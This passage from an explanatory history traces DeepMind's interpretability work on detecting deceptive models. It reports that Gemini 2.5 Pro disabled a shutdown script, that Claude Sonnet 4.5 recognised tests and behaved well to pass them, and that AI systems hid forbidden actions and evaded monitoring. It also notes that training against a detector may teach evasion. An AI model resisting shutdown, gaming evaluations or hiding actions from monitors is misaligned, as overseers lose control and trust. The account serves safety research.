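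The plan also addressed the worry that training a model against a detector teaches it to evade the detector. The team could do this training on purpose and, if the model seemed likely to learn to deceive the detector, use the result to show decision-makers the danger.

Krakovna and Shah called scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily judge), mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations "particularly big bets". They gave no staff numbers or budgets, so the phrase is better evidence of the team's priorities than of its spending. They also warned that the talk represented the alignment team's views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed, and that it was not a detailed or complete plan. Some readers still took it for such a plan, and Krakovna changed the post's title.

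DeepMind and OpenAI both planned to use human feedback to build the components of their plans. DeepMind's team was less confident than OpenAI that these components would work by default, so it relied more on enablers such as interpretability.

Krakovna had already used the same two categories in a personal overview of alignment research in June 2022. That overview listed the enablers as mechanistic interpretability, the study of bad incentives, and theoretical foundations, such as what it means for a system to have goals. By March 2023, the enablers category was about detection, and interpretability had moved from a general list of useful research to a specific place in a plan for catching dangerous models.

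### Who started the team, and who led it?

The slides list mechanistic interpretability, led by Mikulik, as one of five projects on Shah's Alignment Team. Process-based feedback, an Alignment Team project in May 2022, now appears under the Scalable Alignment Team. The two teams had therefore divided the main ways of examining a model's reasoning between them.

The slides are the best evidence of who was in charge in early 2023, because the people who ran the work wrote them at the time. But they don't show who started it. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, wrote that McGrath, who had left DeepMind and co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire, had "founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team". Deng was a Goodfire employee announcing its funding, and so had reason to describe the founders' careers as impressively as possible. On its website, Goodfire makes the weaker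 claim that its staff include "founding members of interpretability efforts" at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

McGrath claims less in his own accounts. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that he had moved into machine learning from a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics, joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and turned to interpretability there. His short biography for the training programme MATS, *Thomas McGrath*, lists interpretability work on AlphaZero and language models, research on training data and human feedback, and tests of general-purpose agents, but not founding a team.

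These accounts are compatible if "founded" means that McGrath was among the first people at DeepMind to do this research. That is plausible because the chess study came out more than a year before the slides. Or he may have set up a formal team that Mikulik took over before March 2023, but the documents from 2022 and early 2023 do not confirm this. In May 2022, Shah and Irving described interpretability as a project within the Alignment Team.

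The word "team" was in use by February 2023, when Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Neel Nanda as a former Anthropic researcher who was about to join DeepMind's "language model interpretability team". Arthur Conmy, who developed the circuit-finding method ACDC and later joined DeepMind, uses the same name for his team on his website. Others, including MATS in its biography *Neel Nanda*, call the group Nanda now leads the mechanistic interpretability team. The two names appear to refer to the same group.

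In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda recalled that he had expected to be an individual researcher on the team and ended up running it "by accident". The lead stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived, and Nanda gradually took over. He didn't name the lead, but it was most likely Mikulik, whom the slides list as leader at about the time Nanda joined.

The change may have taken until late 2023. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, the interviewer still introduced Nanda as a research engineer. The episode came out on 21 September 2023, according to the Podcast Addict listing, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023). The interview may have been recorded earlier, or Nanda may have been doing the job without the title.

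Tracr's author list is written evidence that the separate projects were coming together. McGrath and Mikulik had worked on the earlier studies, and Mikulik was one of the paper's two corresponding authors. Its first author, David Lindner, had co-written the November 2022 threat model, and another author, János Kramár, co-wrote a post on power-seeking with Krakovna in February 2023. People who had studied networks in games and simple prediction tasks were now working with people who wrote about how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of DeepMind's earlier interpretability papers had combined the two groups.

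The alignment team's new programme did not include everyone, and concept-based research continued alongside it. McGrath is the only person who worked on both the chess study and Tracr. Been Kim also worked on the chess study, and she and Lisa Schut later led the work with grandmasters. In the other half of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that Kim runs a different interpretability team at DeepMind and that its work has a very different flavour from most mechanistic interpretability.

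### Anthropic's methods and one of its researchers

Anthropic's work probably had the most influence on when the programme started and what methods it used. According to Nanda, Anthropic published its two main papers on transformers in late 2021 and early 2022. In May 2022, Shah and Irving described their own interpretability project as similar to Anthropic's work. A few weeks later, Krakovna's overview illustrated mechanistic interpretability with three examples from outside DeepMind: a circuit that recognises cars by their wheels and windows, Anthropic's induction heads, and a method for finding and editing facts in a language model.

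The influence goes deep into Tracr's mathematics. Lindner and colleagues took their description of attention from the first of Anthropic's two papers, which Nanda had co-written. It represents each attention head with two matrices. If x_i is the row of numbers in the residual stream at position i, then

s_ij = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ

is the head's score for position j. After the scores have become attention weights a_ij, the head adds

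a_i1 x_1 W_OV + a_i2 x_2 W_OV + …

to the residual stream at position i. W_QK determines where the head looks, and W_OV determines what it brings back. Tracr can therefore translate the two halves of a program's attention step separately. In the program that calculates the fraction of x's, `select` becomes a W_QK that gives high scores to the current and earlier positions. `aggregate` becomes a W_OV that reads `is_x` and writes the average into `frac_prevs`.

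Nanda then brought direct experience of this approach to DeepMind. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and tried three safety internships, none of which he much enjoyed, before Chris Olah hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He later worked independently and studied a one-layer transformer that did modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock.

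Nanda found that the network treats numbers as rotations around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. The network represents the two angles by their sines and cosines and combines them using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Nanda could identify these terms in the activations and see the network multiply them. This explains how the network gets its answer, which the chess probes could not do for AlphaZero. However, the network is tiny and its task has an exact mathematical solution.

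McGrath also credited Anthropic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability had long been unfashionable, partly because many people thought there was nothing meaningful to find inside networks. He thought Olah's persistence had helped change this.

Anthropic's example cannot explain why DeepMind researchers had looked inside networks before 2021, and it does not explain why the alignment team followed it rather than one of the many other examples in AI research. Showing that Anthropic's papers caused the project would require knowing when the team started it and what the team was considering beforehand. The hiring post shows only that the project existed by May 2022.

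### From games to language models

A change in which systems seemed dangerous could also explain the timing. DeepMind's earlier interpretability work used coin tosses, mazes and chess. The team Nanda joined had language models in its name. In the slides, Krakovna and Shah explained why these models mattered. They expected AGI to come from scaled-up foundation models without many more fundamental innovations. If they were right, studying language models in 2023 would reveal more about a future AGI than studying AlphaZero.

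Language models were also starting to look easier to study. Krakovna wrote in June 2022 that methods for finding circuits in image networks had also worked on transformers, which made her optimistic about future systems with somewhat different designs. Nanda was optimistic for a similar reason. He and his colleagues at Anthropic had found induction heads in a two-layer model, and in February 2023 he said that they occurred in every transformer researchers had checked, up to about 13 billion parameters. By the time of his interview with The Inside View, he had also found them in Chinchilla, DeepMind's unreleased 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers could evidently learn something about much larger models by studying very small ones, at least for this component.

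But working on language models doesn't necessarily lead to interpretability or safety research. Chan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, investigated in-context learning in 2022 by changing the training data, and did not present the work as safety research. The move to language models is therefore a better explanation of which networks the alignment team examined than of why it wanted to look inside them. Neither McGrath nor Mikulik has given a first-hand explanation of the move. McGrath's biography lists his work on AlphaZero and on language models together, without a reason for moving from one to the other.

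### Did the threat model come first?

The threat model gives the clearest reason to look inside a model, because good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims if the model might be deceptive. But the group published the threat model in November 2022, almost six months after the hiring post listed interpretability as a current project, so the published version cannot have started the work.

Krakovna's overview, which appeared less than three weeks after the hiring post, already suggested using interpretability tools to detect deceptive models or to give feedback on their reasoning, and it cited a forthcoming paper by Shah and others for more detail. The team was therefore familiar with the threat model's main argument by the middle of 2022, and may simply have used the threat model to write down what its members had believed for some time.

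People outside DeepMind had the same worry. Before starting at DeepMind, Nanda said on AXRP that it might be hard to tell whether a very capable system was aligned, had learned to deceive people or was exploiting flaws in its training. He cared more about finding out whether a particular system was safe than about explaining deep learning in general. He thought general explanations might even increase existential risk by helping people build stronger systems. His example was a paper on a rival to the transformer, which compared the rival's design with induction heads and might have taken inspiration from them.

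In Nanda's view, being able to check one system for misalignment with two years of intensive work would be reasonably useful. Finding out in a day whether a system was deceptive would be more useful. Building automatic checks for other alignment researchers, or using the measurements in training, would be more ambitious still. These goals closely match the role of interpretability in DeepMind's plan, although Nanda had formed them elsewhere. A concern common among alignment researchers can explain why DeepMind's team wanted interpretability, but not why the team acted in 2022 rather than a few years earlier.

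The threat model helps explain why interpretability became a higher priority after the work had begun. In May 2022, interpretability was one of seven projects. In March 2023, it was one of three big bets in a plan built around detecting a system that hides its goals. The Alignment Team's own rule required a case for the project, which would be the best evidence of why the work began, but the team did not publish it.

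### The interests of a few researchers

McGrath and Mikulik were working on explanations of neural networks by 2020, before Anthropic's papers on transformers and the alignment team's plan. McGrath recalled that his interest in AI began earlier, with a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about how networks represent thoughts as lists of numbers. In a well-known example of this idea, a language network's numbers for "king" and "queen" differ in a similar way to its numbers for "man" and "woman".

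Nanda said on AXRP that he did interpretability partly because it was "really fun", and that this mattered quite a lot to him. Personal interests can shape a small field. He told The Inside View that interpretability had grown from about five people to between 30 and 50, so a company could become important in the field by employing a handful of researchers.

DeepMind's safety researchers also seem to have had some freedom to follow such interests. In his 2025 interview, Nanda said that his team had "quite a lot of autonomy" to choose its work, but that getting a technique into a product was much harder. He said that people in large companies have different responsibilities and priorities, and thought that much useful safety work would happen late or never if safety teams didn't start it. His account makes it plausible that interpretability grew from the bottom up, though he was describing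 the company two years after the slides.

These recollections come from people who went on to lead interpretability work and may overstate the importance of their early enthusiasm. Enthusiasm also doesn't explain why Krakovna and Shah, neither of whom worked on Tracr, gave the project such a high priority. Mikulik is best placed to explain this, having worked on the earlier studies and led the project when the team presented its plan. Mikulik's account could show whether the alignment team recruited existing interpretability researchers for its plan, or whether those researchers persuaded the team to include them.

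## How well have the reasons for the programme held up?

The alignment team's March 2023 plan relied on methods that researchers had mostly tried on small networks. For the plan to succeed, these methods would have to work on large language models, explain enough of a model's reasoning to reveal its aims, and catch dangerous behaviour in practice.

### Do the methods work on large language models?

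Four months after the plan, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, which others had studied in some of the best-known earlier work. Mikulik had proposed the project, and Shah, Irving and Nanda were co-authors. One stated reason for it was that the alignment team hoped to detect deceptive alignment.

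The researchers studied multiple-choice questions, including one that asks when Marx thought religion would disappear. The correct option, about a socialist revolution, is labelled C. To answer, a model has to identify the correct option and then give its letter. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the second part, as their accuracy shows when compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

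| Parameters | Scored by the letter | Scored by the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it, not how it finds the right answer. They used six topics on which the model did particularly well.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Each adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much it directly adds to the final score of each letter. If a component adds c_A, c_B, c_C and c_D to the four scores and the right answer is C, its net contribution is

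c_C − (c_A + c_B + c_C + c_D)/4.

A head that adds 2 to the score for C and nothing to the others contributes 1.5, while a head that adds 2 to all four contributes nothing. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 of the 5,200 components accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

To check this result, the researchers recorded the outputs of the 45 components on one question and inserted them while Chinchilla processed another. If the answer to the first question was C and the second was A, Chinchilla tended to choose C. The 45 outputs were enough to recover most of its accuracy on the first question.

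The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to whichever of the four letters belongs to the right answer and raise that letter's score. To select the letter, each head compares a list of numbers from the end of the prompt with a list from each letter. The researchers could reduce these lists to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. They guessed that the three dimensions represented something like "nth item in a list".

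That is not the whole explanation, because the reduced heads worked less well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. An explanation that worked on familiar questions therefore partly failed on unfamiliar ones, which matters because a safety team would most want to predict what a model does in situations nobody has tested.

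Much of the circuit also remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions mattered much less when replaced one at a time, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work labour-intensive. The tools ran on a model of this size, which had not been certain beforehand, but they did not fully explain even this small skill.

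### Models that compensate for missing parts

In the same month, McGrath, Rahtz, Mikulik and two colleagues (2023) described a more general obstacle in *The Hydra Effect*. Researchers often judge how important a part of a network is by removing it and measuring the damage. The team tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts to complete a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (correct answer "baseball").

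For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

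This happened because later layers compensated for the removed one. As an invented example, suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to the score for "baseball". Removing it should lower the score by at least 10 points. But in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the loss, so the score would fall by only about 3.

Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its own contribution. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word, and lowered it less when the score was already down. A layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation, but nearly all of that compensation came from the MLP layers.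 The study's most precise result is therefore mostly about weaker suppression, and much less about one attention layer replacing another.

Earlier researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause because they found the behaviour in a model trained without dropout. They suggested that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network and so favour backups, but called this conjecture. They also did not know what the compensating layers respond to, whether the same heads compensate each time, or how common the effect is in ordinary text.

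The effect makes some negative results hard to interpret, since a component may matter a lot even if removing it changes little. The researchers had found it while trying to automate such removals with an algorithm similar to ACDC. Because the compensation was incomplete, they thought automatic methods would still detect some signal. Researchers were still working on the problem three years later, for example in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

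### Can researchers explain a model's reasoning completely?

For much of 2024, DeepMind's interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large fixed set. Researchers hoped each latent would represent one concept, which would undo superposition and make any set of activations readable.

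It was hard to tell whether this worked, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. The team therefore chose a practical test. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on others that differed in source and style. These included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

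The team expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn coincidences in the training data than a linear probe that uses every activation. The results went the other way:

- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. When given one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, it would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.
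- A classifier based on a single latent could not even fit the training data.
- A classifier based on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The probes lost less than 0.25 percentage points on familiar prompts but four to five points on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder apparently discarded some of the information that generalises.

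Smith and colleagues pointed out that the comparison slightly favoured the linear probes. By looking at individual autoencoder latents, they had noticed that questions appeared only among the harmless prompts, and they removed this and similar clues before the final test. Without the autoencoders, the linear probes might have learned to look for question marks. But the researchers thought simpler methods could have found the same problems. They also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should win this test, since "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts.

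They would not have changed direction because of one task, but other evidence supported the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, found similar shortcomings and matched several apparent advantages of autoencoders with simple methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, much as Tracr uses known programs, so that the results could be checked against a correct answer. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

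The team reduced its work on autoencoders but still considered them useful for noticing things nobody had thought to look for.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they were disappointed with progress towards it, both their own and other people's. Autoencoders still left large errors, self-repair made it hard to get clear results from experiments, and most techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length or use tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that earlier safety researchers could only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested.

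Nanda had been moving in this direction for some time. In July 2025, he told Wiblin that he no longer hoped to fully reverse-engineer models and now saw interpretability as one safeguard among several.

Under the new approach, a project needs a goal that matters for AGI safety and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. If they are exploring out of curiosity, they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything testable. In the post, they thank Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". Shah had proposed practical tasks in 2023 to guard against researchers fooling themselves.

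One of the team's examples needed no access to a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified that the shutdown did, it always complied, although others found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted. This supports Segerie's 2023 argument that simpler methods could often achieve what people wanted from interpretability.

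Another example supports the alignment team's original argument. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey then changed its activations:

new activations = old activations − k × v.

Here v is a direction associated with being tested, and k sets the strength of the change. The researchers found v by comparing activations from one pair of prompts. With less awareness of the test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

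This is close to what the alignment team had worried about in 2022, but it does not show that Sonnet 4.5 had a hidden long-term goal. The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself cause some of the 8%. Nanda and colleagues thought this unlikely but said researchers have to check for it. The method required very little understanding of the model, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

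### The case for more ambitious research

Four days after the team announced its change of direction, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Gao thought the field was finding simpler and more accurate circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. This is a reasonable reply to the Sonnet result, because a full explanation of v would settle whether removing it also caused misbehaviour.

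A critic of the DeepMind post objected to its method for choosing projects, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have justified their work by its expected effects within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accepted that this might be true and said members of their team disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They wanted some researchers to continue it, but thought the field already did a disproportionate amount because researchers enjoy it.

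Neither side has strong evidence about the long term. Two years of disappointing results are a good reason for one team to change its priorities, but they can't show what another ten years would bring. The optimists also have an interest in the outcome. Goodfire, the company McGrath co-founded, says people can build frontier AI systems they understand, and its business depends on this being true.

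Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One of Potts's examples is that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival to the transformer. This is a success for people who want interpretability to be useful, but it is more awkward for the alignment team, because in 2023 Nanda had named this kind of influence as a way interpretability might increase existential risk.

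### Can activations reveal danger in models people use?

By early 2026, Google was using probes to help protect Gemini, its main family of language models, from misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this. Shah and Nanda also co-wrote the paper, and Kramár had previously worked on Tracr, the Chinchilla study and the Hydra study.

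The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. A company could use a second language model to check every request, but this is expensive. A probe costs a tiny fraction as much because it uses activations that Gemini has to calculate anyway, and the best probes were about as accurate as a language model.

Combining a probe with the language model seemed to produce fewer mistakes than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The combined system lets a request through if the probe's score is clearly low, flags it if the score is clearly high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model.

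Probes remained weaker on inputs unlike their training data. The simple linear probes that had been almost perfect in the March 2025 test did much worse on a more varied set of inputs. New designs and more varied training data helped, but Kramár and colleagues did not solve the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

This is the clearest practical success of DeepMind's work on model internals, but it differs from what the alignment team set out to do. The team's threat model concerned a model's own goals, and the probes detect what a user wants. Misuse is also easier to study, because experts can label harmful requests, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of models known to have developed hidden goals by themselves. Nanda and colleagues warned that a lie detector might do very well on a test by catching explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.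 The method is also closer to the probes used in the chess study than to the circuits work the alignment team took up in 2022, since a probe can be useful even if nobody knows how the model uses the information.

Anthropic, whose work had inspired DeepMind's project, has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but now gave more priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult. The two companies did not reach this view entirely independently, because Lindsey had commented on a draft of DeepMind's post a year earlier.

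Lindsey's reasons also make the original argument for looking inside models stronger than it was in 2025. DeepMind's team had found written reasoning surprisingly informative, as in the shutdown case. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, reading a model's written reasoning, which is simpler than interpretability, will become less useful.

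AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers now use interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" in such incidents. They have made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on such tools in its products. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
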